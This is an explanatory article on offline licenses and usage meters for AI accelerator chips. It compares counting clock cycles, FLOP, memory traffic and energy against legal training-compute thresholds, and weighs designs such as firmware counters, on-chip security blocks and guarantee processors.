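# On-chip operation counters and usage metering for AI compute licenses

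## What an offline license for an AI chip is

An offline license is a digitally signed message that permits a computer chip to do a stated amount of work. The proposed licenses are for AI chips, also called accelerators, which are processors built for the matrix arithmetic of AI, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) in data centers. The chip would count its own work, subtract the count from the licensed amount, and slow down or stop when nothing was left. The license is "offline" because the chip needs no live connection to the issuer, and the license can arrive as an ordinary file. Researchers published most of the designs in 2024 and 2025, mainly as a way for governments to enforce rules on who may use large amounts of computing power for AI. Nobody has publicly shown a mainstream AI chip that enforces such a license.

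*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simplest design. Its example license is a small file that names one particular chip, carries a license number, and grants $10^{15}$ clock cycles. A cycle is one tick of the clock that paces the chip's circuits. The chip's owner gets the file from the authorizer, the party whose key signs licenses (a regulator, in this design), and loads it. The chip checks that the license is genuine, unused and meant for this chip, then adds $10^{15}$ to its allowance, the amount of work it may still do. The chip then works normally while the allowance falls with each cycle. At two billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for such a chip, $10^{15}$ cycles last 500,000 seconds, or just under six days. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts and checks its memory for another license. If it finds none, it sends an error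 message requesting one and stays halted until one arrives.

An owner in good standing might notice little of this, because software could request and load licenses ahead of time. A stolen chip would stop working after some days. The regulator could disable it by no longer signing licenses for it, without having to find the chip or send it anything. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, compares this to a deadman's switch, which cuts the power when the operator lets go. He thinks this design is necessary because an "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip that is shielded, offline, and in an unknown place.

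### The security machinery underneath

The scheme relies on a few standard computer security components, including firmware, the low-level software that a manufacturer supplies with a chip and that controls the hardware beneath any user's program. In Petrie's 2024 design, the firmware checks the license and subtracts the chip's usage from the licensed amount.

A digital signature lets the firmware tell a real license from a forged one. The signer keeps a private key, which is a secret number, and gives out a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed that exact message, but cannot use the public key to sign a new one. The signer usually signs a hash of the message, which is a short string computed from the whole text by a fixed formula. Changing even one character of the message changes the hash completely. The chip needs to store only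 the authorizer's public key, so an attacker who cuts the chip open and reads its memory cannot use what is there to forge licenses.

An owner could still try to replace the firmware with a version that never counts. Secure boot guards against this. When the power comes on, the chip checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware and will not start if the check fails. Attestation lets the chip send outsiders signed statements about itself, such as which firmware version it runs. The chip signs them with its own private key, called the device key. The manufacturer keeps a list of the matching public keys, so a regulator can check that a statement came from a real chip.

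Most of this is in daily use. In *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Aarne, Fist and Withers point out that on-chip mechanisms keep unauthorized applications off the iPhone, and that Google uses them to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. They add that commercial versions are typically not designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, which may describe the owner of a licensed AI chip.

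### License, meter and throttling action

Kulp and colleagues, in a January 2024 report for the research organization RAND, divided any licensing mechanism into a license, a meter and a throttling action. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses the same division. The license states how much work the chip may do. The meter tracks how much it has done, in clock cycles, arithmetic operations, energy or some other quantity. The throttling action reduces the chip's performance when no valid license is present, either overall or in one function, such as transferring data to memory.

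Separating the license, the meter and the throttle is useful because each can fail while the other two work. If the license is forged or reused, an accurate meter counts down from an allowance that nobody granted. If an attacker tampers with the meter's wiring, a genuine license never runs out. If the chip's owner has disabled the throttle, a correct count of zero has no effect. Strong cryptography protects only the license, which is probably the easiest of the three to protect.

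The meter is also useful without the other two. The chip can sign its count and send it out as a usage report, which informs an outsider but does not restrict the chip's use. CNAS distinguishes "verification", where a chip's user makes claims that another party can check, from "operating licenses", which enforce limits on use. Both need a secure meter, meaning a counter that the owner cannot reset, lower or bypass. Today's AI chips already contain performance counters, but engineers designed them for debugging and tuning, and users can reset them.

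An offline license is a file that the chip reads. It is different from an export license, which is a legal document by which a government lets a company ship goods abroad. Either can exist without the other, but a government might tie them together, and CNAS suggests doing so for shipments to places with a high risk of diversion.

### What a meter leaves out

A meter does not establish where a chip is. O'Gara and colleagues treat location verification as a separate mechanism. In the usual proposal, servers at known places send the chip a challenge over the internet, the chip signs a reply with its device key, and the delay gives an estimate of the chip's distance from each server. A chip could pass that test every hour while running a forbidden training job. A location check might, however, expose a smuggled chip that would otherwise run under a license an accomplice had obtained with a false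 application.

Metering differs from remote monitoring, in which an outside party watches or controls what runs on the chip. Petrie argues that owners would probably rather send occasional reports and enter licenses than give regulators remote access. For chips with no network connection, the owner could collect the device numbers and email them in. CNAS also says that on-chip governance doesn't require secret monitoring of users or back doors in the hardware.

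This seems right about the contents of the work, since a count of cycles contains no code, data or model, but the authorizer may still learn other things. Petrie acknowledges that an applicant might be asked for the owner's identity, the purpose of the work and the location. An authorizer who grants small allowances also learns from the requests roughly how busy each chip is. Regardless of what the authorizer can see, it has considerable control because it can withhold a signature.

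### The proposals

Research in this area began with monitoring, and proposals for licenses followed a year later. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that firmware on each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so that inspectors could later compare the snapshots with the developer's record of the training run. His system did not include a way to stop a chip. In January 2024, reports from Kulp and colleagues at RAND and from CNAS described, in broad outline, licenses that could. Petrie's firmware paper of the same year described one design step by step and estimated that, in the best case, manufacturers could deliver it within twelve months, including to chips already sold. In August 2024, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, proposed a more general device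 for international governance, a "guarantee processor" sealed in with the AI chip that observes its traffic and applies rules to it. O'Gara and colleagues drew on a workshop held that same month with researchers from hardware security, machine learning and policy, and their 2025 report is largely a survey with a list of open questions. Petrie's 2025 off-switch paper moved the license check from firmware into the chip's circuitry, with thousands of small "security blocks" that each have their own allowance and control some logic the chip needs to work.

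These papers share a mechanism more than a purpose. At least three aims run through them, and they ask different things of the meter.

**Export control.** The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers get around the restrictions. Under licensing, a smuggled chip would regularly need new licenses, so someone would have to keep filing false applications. A regulator who found chips missing at an inspection could also stop issuing licenses for them. Petrie hopes manufacturers would cooperate because licensing might let them sell to customers whom the rules now exclude. Export control needs only a rough count of a chip's usage. Petrie chose to count clock cycles partly because he only wanted to switch chips on or off, and counting cycles is close to measuring running time.

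The operation count itself matters for large training runs because laws have begun to set thresholds based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. (FLOP/s is a measure of speed.) The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, and its developer must then assess risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, until the next administration revoked it in January 2025.

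Lawmakers picked compute because more of it has tended to produce more capable models. O'Gara and colleagues cite the "scaling law" that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, a power-law relation between a model's performance and the computing power, data and parameters that go into it. Compute also has practical advantages over data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and hard to count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes compute as detectable, because large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity; excludable, because a government can restrict access to chips; and quantifiable.

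Training compute is still only a proxy for what a model can do, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated as training runs grow. Shavit noted in 2023 that scaling laws could not reliably predict what a given model would do in practice, and that people can cause serious harm with small models or by further training existing ones. O'Gara and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grows more than fourfold a year. At that rate, a fixed threshold falls a factor of ten behind the frontier in about twenty months. Ansari reports a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to $10^{26}$ FLOP for similar reasons.

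A chip that performed $10^{15}$ FLOP every second, roughly the rated speed of Nvidia's H100 in a number format common in training, would take about 317 years to reach the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP. Ten thousand such chips would take about twelve days at full speed, and longer in practice. So no single chip comes near the threshold, and its count is informative only when somebody adds it to the counts of all the other chips in the same run. Nobody currently does this independently. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that none has a technical means of checking them.

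To protect against theft of a regulator's private key, which would let the thief create unlimited licenses, Petrie suggests that several regulators, or a fraction of them such as two thirds, sign each license. His off-switch paper also considers shared approval as a way to govern chips, which would run only with the cryptographic consent of several independent parties. These might be countries under a treaty, though he leaves the choice open. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists offline licensing as one way to change restrictions on chips over time under an agreement.

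Requiring more signatures makes a license harder to forge, but it also means fewer regulators need to refuse for the chips to stop. If any two of three regulators can approve a license, a thief must steal two keys, and the chips stop only if two regulators refuse. If all three must sign, a thief needs three keys, but any one regulator can stop all the chips alone. For this aim, who holds the keys matters much more than what the chips count.

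### Who the meter has to withstand

How much security a chip needs depends on who has it. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and counts anyone who tries to get around the mechanism as an "adversary", including a company dodging a reporting rule. Roughly, the owner in a minimally adversarial setting will not go to much trouble to defeat the meter. In a covertly adversarial setting, the owner would cheat, but only in secret. Shavit assumes this kind of opponent throughout, defining a "covert adversary" as one who breaks a rule only if he can still appear to comply. An openly adversarial owner does not care who finds out, which is the natural assumption about smuggled chips in a country that admits no inspectors.

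The right kind of protection depends on whether the opponent is covert or open. Against a covert opponent, it may be enough that any attempt to open the chip leaves a lasting mark, provided that somebody inspects the chip. CNAS regards this kind of tamper evidence as a feasible next step after firmware licenses. A mark is useless against an open opponent, so the chip itself has to resist tampering or stop working.

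Petrie's two designs differ in the attackers they are meant to resist. He concedes that the firmware version is open to physical attack, but relies on such attacks needing expensive equipment and being hard to repeat on thousands of chips. The off-switch version is meant mainly to resist a secret project with a budget of around \$1 billion and real hardware expertise, and more ambitiously, a state that attacks the chips openly. Even then, the goal is to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips, so a laboratory that spent months unlocking a single chip would not have defeated it.

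Ansari instead sorts opponents by resources, into commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups, and states, and argues that the right standard for governance hardware is tamper-evidence backed by inspection, as in nuclear verification. A claim that a meter is "secure" needs to specify both the opponent's resources and whether it would cheat openly. Tamper-evident chips could deter a state that has signed a treaty and would cheat only in secret, provided that even superb laboratories could not hide the signs of tampering. They would not deter a small smuggling ring that is openly adversarial, even if it had hardly any money.

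## Which quantity the chip should count

Petrie's example license grants clock cycles, while the EU's threshold for training compute is a number of floating-point operations. Converting one into the other requires assumptions about the chip and its workload. An owner who wants more out of a license can choose workloads for which those assumptions are wrong.

O'Gara and colleagues, adapting a table from the RAND report by Kulp and colleagues, list seven quantities a meter could track: uses of the floating-point units, uses of the integer units, data moved to and from memory, data sent to other AI chips, data sent over the link to the host computer, energy, and clock cycles. They also quote two simpler candidates from the same report, wall-clock time and uptime.

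### Time, arithmetic, data and energy

Uptime is the time the chip is powered on, while wall-clock time also includes the time it is off. Cloud customers already rent chips by the hour, so the unit would be familiar. But neither measures how hard the chip worked, and an owner gets more from each licensed hour by keeping the chip busy or buying a faster one. Wall-clock time also requires a trustworthy clock on the chip. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker might slow such a clock by interfering with its power supply or its surroundings.

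Counting uses of the arithmetic units comes closest to measuring training compute in the legal sense. Most of the work in training a neural network is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The RAND table links the floating-point units to high-accuracy matrix multiplication and the integer units to high-speed matrix multiplication. A meter on the floating-point units alone would read zero for a job done entirely in integers, so a chip that can do AI work with either type of unit needs a counter for each. Even with both counters, the counts do not show whether the chip was training a model, running a finished one, or simulating physics.

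The definition of a "use" also matters. Texas Instruments (2023) describes a small embedded chip whose matrix unit performs 1,024 multiply-accumulates (multiplications whose results are added to a running total) in one clock cycle. If a program fills only half of that unit with useful numbers, the unit still runs once, so a license that charged per use would favor programs that keep the unit full. Better algorithms would also let a licensee do more under any such license, because they reach the same result with fewer operations, and no counter on the chip can correct for that.

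The volume of memory transfers covers the movement of a model's weights, its intermediate results (activations) and its training data. Here an owner has a lot of room to economize. Multiplying two matrices with $n$ rows and $n$ columns takes about $2n^3$ operations. If the chip moved each number only once, it would read two matrices and write one, or $3n^2$ numbers in all. That gives

$$\frac{2n^3}{3n^2} = \frac{2n}{3}$$

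operations per number moved, or about 670 when $n$ is 1,000 and 6,700 when $n$ is 10,000. Real chips have limited space for keeping numbers close at hand and must move some of them repeatedly, so the gain is smaller in practice. Still, a job with large matrices does far more arithmetic per byte than a job with small ones, and storing each number in fewer bits stretches the allowance again.

Transfers between AI chips, over links such as Nvidia's NVLink, reflect work that several chips share. Large training runs depend on these links, so counting transfers is attractive for a rule aimed only at large runs. The count is zero for a chip working alone, and an owner could lower it by having the chips exchange results less often or in compressed form. Traffic over PCIe, the standard connection between an AI chip and its host computer, is a poor guide to training compute. PCIe carries training data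 and saved copies of the model, and a small amount of data can require a lot of computation. By a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 600 billion operations to train on one token, which takes up only a few bytes.

Energy use rises when the chip works harder, and an inspector can check it against an electricity meter outside the chip. But an idle chip still draws power, and the number of operations per joule varies with the chip's design, the number format and the clock speed. Running a chip somewhat below its top speed usually yields more operations per joule, so an owner who isn't in a hurry could get more operations out of a license that limits energy by slowing the chip down.

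### The case for clock cycles

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, gives four reasons for licensing cycles. He wants only to switch chips on or off; cycles track running time, which is a simple basis for regulation; all AI chips can track their cycles; and a chip probably has several clocks, which it could compare with one another to detect tampering.

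The argument about enabling and disabling seems the strongest. Because a cycle counter doesn't have to recognize the kind of work a chip is doing, Petrie expects the change to be simpler than the cryptocurrency mining restrictions Nvidia put into some of its chips in 2021.

Cycles measure time only roughly, because many chips change speed with load and temperature. At 1.7 billion cycles a second (1.7 GHz), the example license lasts 6.8 days instead of just under six. An owner can exploit this when a job spends most of its time waiting for memory, which has its own clock. Halving the speed of the chip's main clock then delays the job only a little but nearly halves the cycles it uses. Slowing the clock doesn't help with a job limited by arithmetic, because the chip does the same arithmetic per cycle at any speed. A regulator could prevent this by having the meter count the cycles of a fixed-speed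 clock, but the license would then effectively be for uptime.

Varying speeds also make clocks harder to compare. Two clocks can drift apart for legitimate reasons, so the check needs rules for how far apart they may be, and preferably one clock that never changes speed.

Cycles have less of an advantage in availability than Petrie's list suggests. Ansari reports RAND's finding that Nvidia's H100 already has performance counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power, and traffic over NVLink and PCIe. On that chip, at least, these counters lack only protection from the owner, which a cycle counter also needs.

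O'Gara and colleagues credit Petrie with a further argument, that cycles are an effective proxy for the number of operations used in training. His four reasons don't include it, and it is the weakest claim anyone makes for cycles. A chip that sits idle with its clock running uses up its license as fast as a chip training a model at full speed. What a cycle count does give is an upper limit:

$$\text{operations} \le \text{cycles} \times \text{peak operations per cycle}$$

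The Texas Instruments chip peaks at 2,048 operations per cycle if each multiply-accumulate counts as two. A license for $10^{15}$ cycles on that chip could therefore yield anywhere from zero to about $2 \times 10^{18}$ operations.

### What counts as one operation

Counting operations directly avoids the problem of idle cycles but requires agreement on what an operation is. Texas Instruments treats a multiply-accumulate as two operations, which is how 1,024 of them per cycle, at a billion cycles a second, become an advertised 2 trillion operations a second. A designer could just as reasonably build a counter that goes up by one each time. (In floating-point arithmetic, the usual name for the combined step is a fused multiply-add.)

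The legal convention is to count two. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer two methods for estimating training compute. Developers can work from the hardware,

$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U,$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $L$ the duration in seconds, $H$ the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s and $U$ the average utilization, meaning the share of that peak the chips achieved. Or they can work from the model, using for many language models the approximation

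$$C \approx 6 \cdot P \cdot D,$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The six comes from counting multiplications and additions separately. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction (the forward pass), and in about twice as many when the training program works out how to adjust the parameters (the backward pass). A chip that counted each fused multiply-add as one operation would report half the legal figure, and a run of $1.9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP would appear to fall below the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$.

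**Number formats.** AI chips can store and multiply numbers in 16 bits, 8 bits or, on some recent models, 4 bits. Using fewer bits reduces precision, but halving the width typically about doubles the chip's peak speed. The Commission tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever the precision. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends the same, on the grounds that precision makes only a marginal difference to the capability of models trained with equal numbers of operations. Under this rule, changing format doesn't alter the legal size of a training run, but it can halve the cycles that the run uses. A license that counts cycles therefore allows more training whenever developers learn to train with fewer bits.

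**Sparsity.** Some chips can skip multiplications by zero when the zeros fall in a suitable pattern. If half the values are zero, the maker can advertise twice the speed, though the chip performs no more multiplications. Qualcomm (2025) says its speed figures usually refer to "dense" operations, with no skipping, and calls this the true hardware performance. A meter's designer has to decide whether to count skipped multiplications. The Commission's formula uses "peak theoretical performance" without specifying whether that includes them, although its example for the H100 uses the dense figure, 989 trillion FLOP/s. Models can also be sparse. A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and Erben and colleagues would count only the operations that involve those active parameters.

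Training programs often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again during the backward pass. Recomputing everything adds one more forward pass, so the chips perform about eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. The European Commission (2025) lets developers leave the repeated operations out of the legal compute figure. A counter on the chip would include them and, with full recomputation, read a third higher than that figure, unless software controlled by the owner identified the repeats.

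The same difficulty arises with non-repeated work that the law treats separately. Developers need not include safety evaluations, failed experiments or the training of auxiliary models in a model's training compute. They must include the generation of artificial training data if that data is not publicly accessible, even for samples they threw away. Erben and colleagues had recommended leaving out the generation of reusable artificial data. The arithmetic on the chip is the same under either rule, so a raw count can't be used to determine which operations belong in the total.

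Estimates made in good faith also vary. Erben and colleagues cite a comparison of 23 pairs of estimates, with one in each pair based on the hardware and the other on the model's structure. The two differed by a factor of about 1.4, give or take 0.68. The Commission accepts an error of 30% in a developer's estimate, so the choice between two accepted methods can use up most of that margin. An accurate operation counter would improve the hardware method by removing the guess about utilization, but it would not resolve the questions of definition.

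A regulator would also have to ensure that chips from different companies count in the same way. Nvidia's *GPU telemetry with AI Perf*, the documentation for a performance-testing tool, warns users not to compare readings from Nvidia and AMD chips without first checking the workload, the collection software and the definitions of the metrics.

### From cycles to FLOP

To turn a cycle license into training compute, divide the cycles by the clock speed to get seconds, then multiply by the chip's peak speed and its utilization. Take a chip with an assumed clock of 1.7 GHz, a peak of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s and a utilization of 40%. Petrie's example license lasts

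$$\frac{10^{15}}{1.7 \times 10^{9}} \approx 588{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

or 6.8 days, and covers

$$588{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \approx 2.4 \times 10^{20} \text{ FLOP}.$$

A training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would need about 425,000 such licenses, or roughly 70 million chip-hours. On 100,000 chips, the run would take about 29 days and use a little more than four licenses per chip.

The Commission's H100 example allows a check against a chip with published figures. An unnamed language model took 370,000 GPU-hours to train. Using 989 trillion FLOP/s per GPU and an assumed utilization of 50%, the Commission calculates a total of $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. This calculation doesn't require a clock speed, and the Commission gives none, but at 1.7 GHz the run would have used about 2,260 of Petrie's licenses.

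Utilization is the least certain number in the calculation. Erben and colleagues put it at 20% to 60% for large models. The table below shows what a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would need under different assumptions, all at 1.7 GHz. The last row is for 8-bit numbers, assuming they double the H100's peak speed.

| Chip and format | Utilization | FLOP per license | Licenses needed | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
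| Example chip, $10^{15}$ FLOP/s | 40% | $2.4 \times 10^{20}$ | 425,000 | 69 million |
| H100, 16-bit | 20% | $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ | 859,000 | 140 million |
| H100, 16-bit | 50% | $2.9 \times 10^{20}$ | 344,000 | 56 million |
| H100, 16-bit | 60% | $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ | 286,000 | 47 million |
| H100, 8-bit | 60% | $7.0 \times 10^{20}$ | 143,000 | 23 million |

Suppose a regulator knows only that a company has spent 344,000 licenses on H100s. If all the work went into one training run, that run could have used anywhere from $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP (16-bit, 20% utilization) to $2.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP (8-bit, 60% utilization). If the chips were mostly serving customers or sitting idle, there may have been no large training run.

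If the regulator wants to use cycles to guarantee that nobody exceeds $10^{26}$ FLOP, this uncertainty makes the limit much too strict for almost everybody. The guarantee has to allow for a chip running in 8-bit at its full theoretical speed, which would get about $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP from each license. That caps the company at about 86,000 licenses. An ordinary developer training in 16-bit at 50% utilization would use those up at $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, a quarter of the permitted amount. On a chip with fast 4-bit arithmetic, the cap would have to be lower still.

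### Counting more than one thing

The chip could count several quantities at once. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a secure meter should be able to record arithmetic operations, total instructions, memory transfers, off-chip transfers and the use of tensor cores (Nvidia's matrix-multiplying units). They expect that recording several quantities would make tampering harder and leave regulators some flexibility if the inputs that matter for AI change.

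Combining measurements can also be informative where a single count is not. Ansari reports that the proportion of multiply-accumulates among all instructions helps identify AI work. Classifiers that combine power use, network traffic, memory bandwidth and core activity have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. Those results come from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against owners who disguise their work. The extra counts also give the regulator more information about what a company is doing, so owners might resist them even if they would accept a cycle counter.

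A reasonable compromise would be to write the license in cycles and put the operation count in the usage report. The chip would then stop at a limit that is easy to define, and disputes over recomputation or failed experiments would affect only the report, without shutting down a data center. Petrie expects that a later firmware update could move chips from cycle licenses to finer controls. That would require the chip to already have counters for the finer quantities, placed where its firmware can get reliable readings from them.

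## Where the counter sits in the chip

A count can limit a chip only if it travels from the arithmetic circuits to logic that can stop them. An owner with physical access to the chip can interfere anywhere along that route, and the main designs differ in how long the route is. In one design, firmware would read the performance counters that AI chips already have and halt the chip when its allowance runs out. In another, thousands of small circuits spread across the chip would each keep an allowance and control a nearby piece of logic. In a third, a separate processor would sit between the chip and the rest of the data center and could cut off the chip's data.

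### Performance counters read by firmware

Nvidia's GPUs do their arithmetic in streaming multiprocessors (SMs), each of which contains general arithmetic units and a few tensor cores. Nvidia's *GPU Profiling Metrics* lists readings for how many cycles the SMs and memory were active, and for activity in the tensor cores and the 16-, 32- and 64-bit floating-point units. The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference*, a guide to readings from Nvidia's monitoring software, has separate tensor-core entries for 16-bit, 8-bit and integer work, among others.

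Knowing the format would remove much of the uncertainty in converting cycles to FLOP. The readings are shares of time, though, so a meter would still have to turn them into operations:

$$\text{operations} \approx \text{cycles} \times \sum_f a_f \, p_f$$

Here $a_f$ is the share of cycles in which the units for format $f$ were active, and $p_f$ is the number of operations the chip can do per cycle in that format. The result is too high for a program that only partly fills its tensor cores.

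Something has to read the counters and act on them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites a report that each Nvidia GPU contains 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors, some of which have access to everything in the GPU. Firmware on one of these could read the counters and manage the allowance. Ansari describes a similar idea from RAND, in which extra logic would compare the existing counters with a maximum value taken from the license.

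At present, the chip's owner controls the counters. According to Nvidia's *Manage Performance Counters Reference*, ordinary users have no access by default, but an administrator can give everyone access. The restriction dates from a 2018 security notice, which Nvidia issued after researchers published side-channel attacks on GPUs, in which one program learns about another from indirect measurements. Nvidia's support page for the resulting permission error, *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*, says that the root user always has access. A recent driver offers finer permissions but doesn't change that. The restriction therefore protects against other users of the same machine, but a license meter has to withstand the chip's owner, for whom the administrator would normally work.

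Software also decides when measurement starts and stops. In *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) describe how a program takes one sample, lets the GPU work, takes another sample, and requests the metrics for the interval between them. Work outside that interval isn't counted. They monitored 52 machines with four H100s each for four weeks, at one-minute intervals, and used the data to model energy consumption. Evidently, counters can run for weeks on about 200 GPUs in production if the operator wants the readings. Nvidia also has a monitoring service that collects this kind of data from machines that customers enroll, according to the service's *Data Collection Rationale*.

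Counting can have gaps even when the owner is honest, because different tools can need the same counting hardware. Nvidia therefore tells users to pause routine monitoring while a developer's tool uses that hardware. A license meter can't have a pause command that the owner can use.

To turn performance counters into secure meters, O'Gara and colleagues would allow resets only on set occasions, such as a license renewal. The readings also need a protected route to the part of the chip that signs them, or an attacker could change a correct reading before it is signed. They list how to build this into real chips as an open research question.

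A counter of individual operations also needs many bits. A 64-bit counter holds numbers up to about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, so at $10^{15}$ FLOP a second it wraps around to zero after roughly five hours. Petrie and Aarne set aside 12 bytes for each chip's total, enough for over two million years at that speed.

### Thousands of security blocks

Petrie's off-switch paper puts the allowance and the logic it controls in the same small circuit, leaving almost no route between them. Each security block's allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises with each license written for that block, and falls by one with every operation the block lets through. When the allowance is zero, the block stops the essential logic it controls. The public key for checking licenses is wired permanently into the circuit.

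The working logic in each block can be very simple. Petrie's minimal example is a switch that sends a packet of data left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. Other blocks might do additions. He would put the blocks where signals arrive earlier than they need to, so the extra circuitry doesn't slow the chip. He would also place the security transistors right beside the working ones, so that anyone who cuts into a block risks breaking the chip. An ordinary microcontroller could carry requests and licenses between the blocks and the outside. It wouldn't need much protection, because each block checks its own licenses.

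Most of a block is circuitry for checking signatures, which takes about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate that makes 36,000 transistors, and Petrie rounds up to 40,000. An H100 has 80 billion, so the share that 10,000 blocks would take is

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 40{,}000}{80 \times 10^{9}} = 0.005,$$

or 0.5%. Petrie uses the same figure for the share of the chip's area, which is reasonable if the blocks are packed about as densely as everything else. It leaves out the wiring that brings licenses to 10,000 separate places.

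He also sketches blocks that use AES, a cipher with a shared secret key, and cites an area of 20 square micrometers for one AES circuit in an older, 40-nanometer manufacturing process. That figure must be an error, since a single gate in that process takes up most of a square micrometer and AES needs thousands of gates. But even if each circuit were several hundred times that size, 10,000 of them would probably fit in under 1% of a modern chip, so his conclusion that they take little room still seems right.

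Petrie acknowledges drawbacks besides the area the blocks take up. They could complicate the chip's physical design, and the leading chip designers would have to do much of the work. A flawed block could stop legitimate use, though he thinks designers can manage this risk with the methods they already use for other third-party circuits. The blocks' requests would also send about 10 kilobytes of data off the chip, which might worry operators of isolated data centers because secrets could leave by the same channel. At 16 bytes per request, 10 kilobytes is enough for several hundred blocks, while a chip with 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes.

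Adding more blocks also raises the risk that at least one is flawed. If the failure of any one of 10,000 blocks ruins the chip's output, each block's failure probability must be at most about one in a million to keep the chip's below 1%. The designer could let the chip bypass failed blocks, but an attacker could then use the same mechanism to bypass blocks that work.

The design is a poor way to measure usage. Each block counts its own kind of operation, such as packets routed or additions performed, so the chip has thousands of separate allowances in different units and no total in FLOP. The allowances also run down unevenly. If every block gets the same allowance, a block twice as busy as the average runs out when the average block still has half left, and the chip starts to fail. An authorizer could give busy blocks more, based on a typical workload, but this would disadvantage owners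 whose work isn't typical. Petrie leaves to future work a signed record of the operations each block has let through.

### A separate guarantee processor

The guarantee processor is a trusted processor sealed in with the accelerator. It is part of a proposal for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEGs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives an overview of the proposal, and Petrie and Aarne's paper covers the engineering. Both are in a three-part series that the British research agency ARIA commissioned.

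The processor could get data from the accelerator's memory, the instructions sent to it, its network traffic, its performance counters and its power use. How reliable these sources are depends on where the processor is. Petrie and Aarne favor an "interlock", a position on the main data path that everything entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through. An interlock can stop the accelerator by withholding data, and its designers don't need to know much about how the accelerator works internally.

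The closer the interlock is to the arithmetic, the more data it has to handle. Petrie and Aarne put an H100's memory traffic at roughly 3,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 over NVLink to neighboring GPUs and 128 over PCIe toward the wider network. They therefore suggest starting with the network interface controller (NIC), which connects the accelerators in a server to the rest of the cluster. Modern NICs handle up to 100 gigabytes a second and already contain programmable processors and encryption circuits. Data center operators can also swap them, as Amazon does in its versions of Nvidia's large server racks.

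A NIC handles data, however, while the accelerator does the arithmetic. Petrie and Aarne work out how interlocks could pass counts to one another without counting the same work twice, but they assume that each interlock has an up-to-date count for its own accelerator. They suggest getting it from performance counters, the code sent to the accelerator, or an estimate based on power. The guarantee processor's count is therefore no more reliable than the local count it uses. If an owner can make the accelerator's counters read low, even a well-protected processor will sign a number that is too low.

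Their more ambitious idea is to have the developer declare each operation as it runs. The count then follows from the declared sizes: multiplying an $m \times k$ matrix by a $k \times n$ matrix takes about $2mkn$ operations. The guarantee processor would recompute a random sample of the results, and Petrie and Aarne would like it to be powerful enough to double-check one of the 192 SMs on a Blackwell chip, the generation after the H100. If 1% of the declared results were false, 300 random checks would catch at least one with a probability of

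$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%.$$

An owner trying to do more computing than a license allows would hide work, and the operations he did declare could all be genuine. To find hidden work, the processor would have to check all the instructions that reach the accelerator, or look for changes in memory that no declared operation explains. Petrie and Aarne consider both kinds of access, but caution that a skilled attacker might falsify what the processor reads from memory when the data passes through other components on the way.

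**Performance cost.** Ansari writes that the published literature hasn't addressed the performance cost of passing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor. That overlooks a rough estimate by Petrie and Aarne, who put the work of encrypting and authenticating data at 75 operations per byte and compare it with the H100's $1.98 \times 10^{15}$ 8-bit operations a second. For all NVLink traffic,

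$$\frac{900 \times 10^{9} \times 75}{1.98 \times 10^{15}} \approx 3.4\%.$$

The same calculation gives about 11% for memory traffic and 0.5% for PCIe. (Their printed calculation for PCIe repeats the memory bandwidth by mistake, but their result is correct for 128 gigabytes a second.) They guess that developers would consider a cost increase significant at 1–2% ordinarily, and at 5% if a regulation required it. If these shares of computing power translate roughly into cost, an interlock on PCIe looks affordable, one on NVLink is borderline, and it would be hard to persuade developers to accept one that encrypted all memory traffic.

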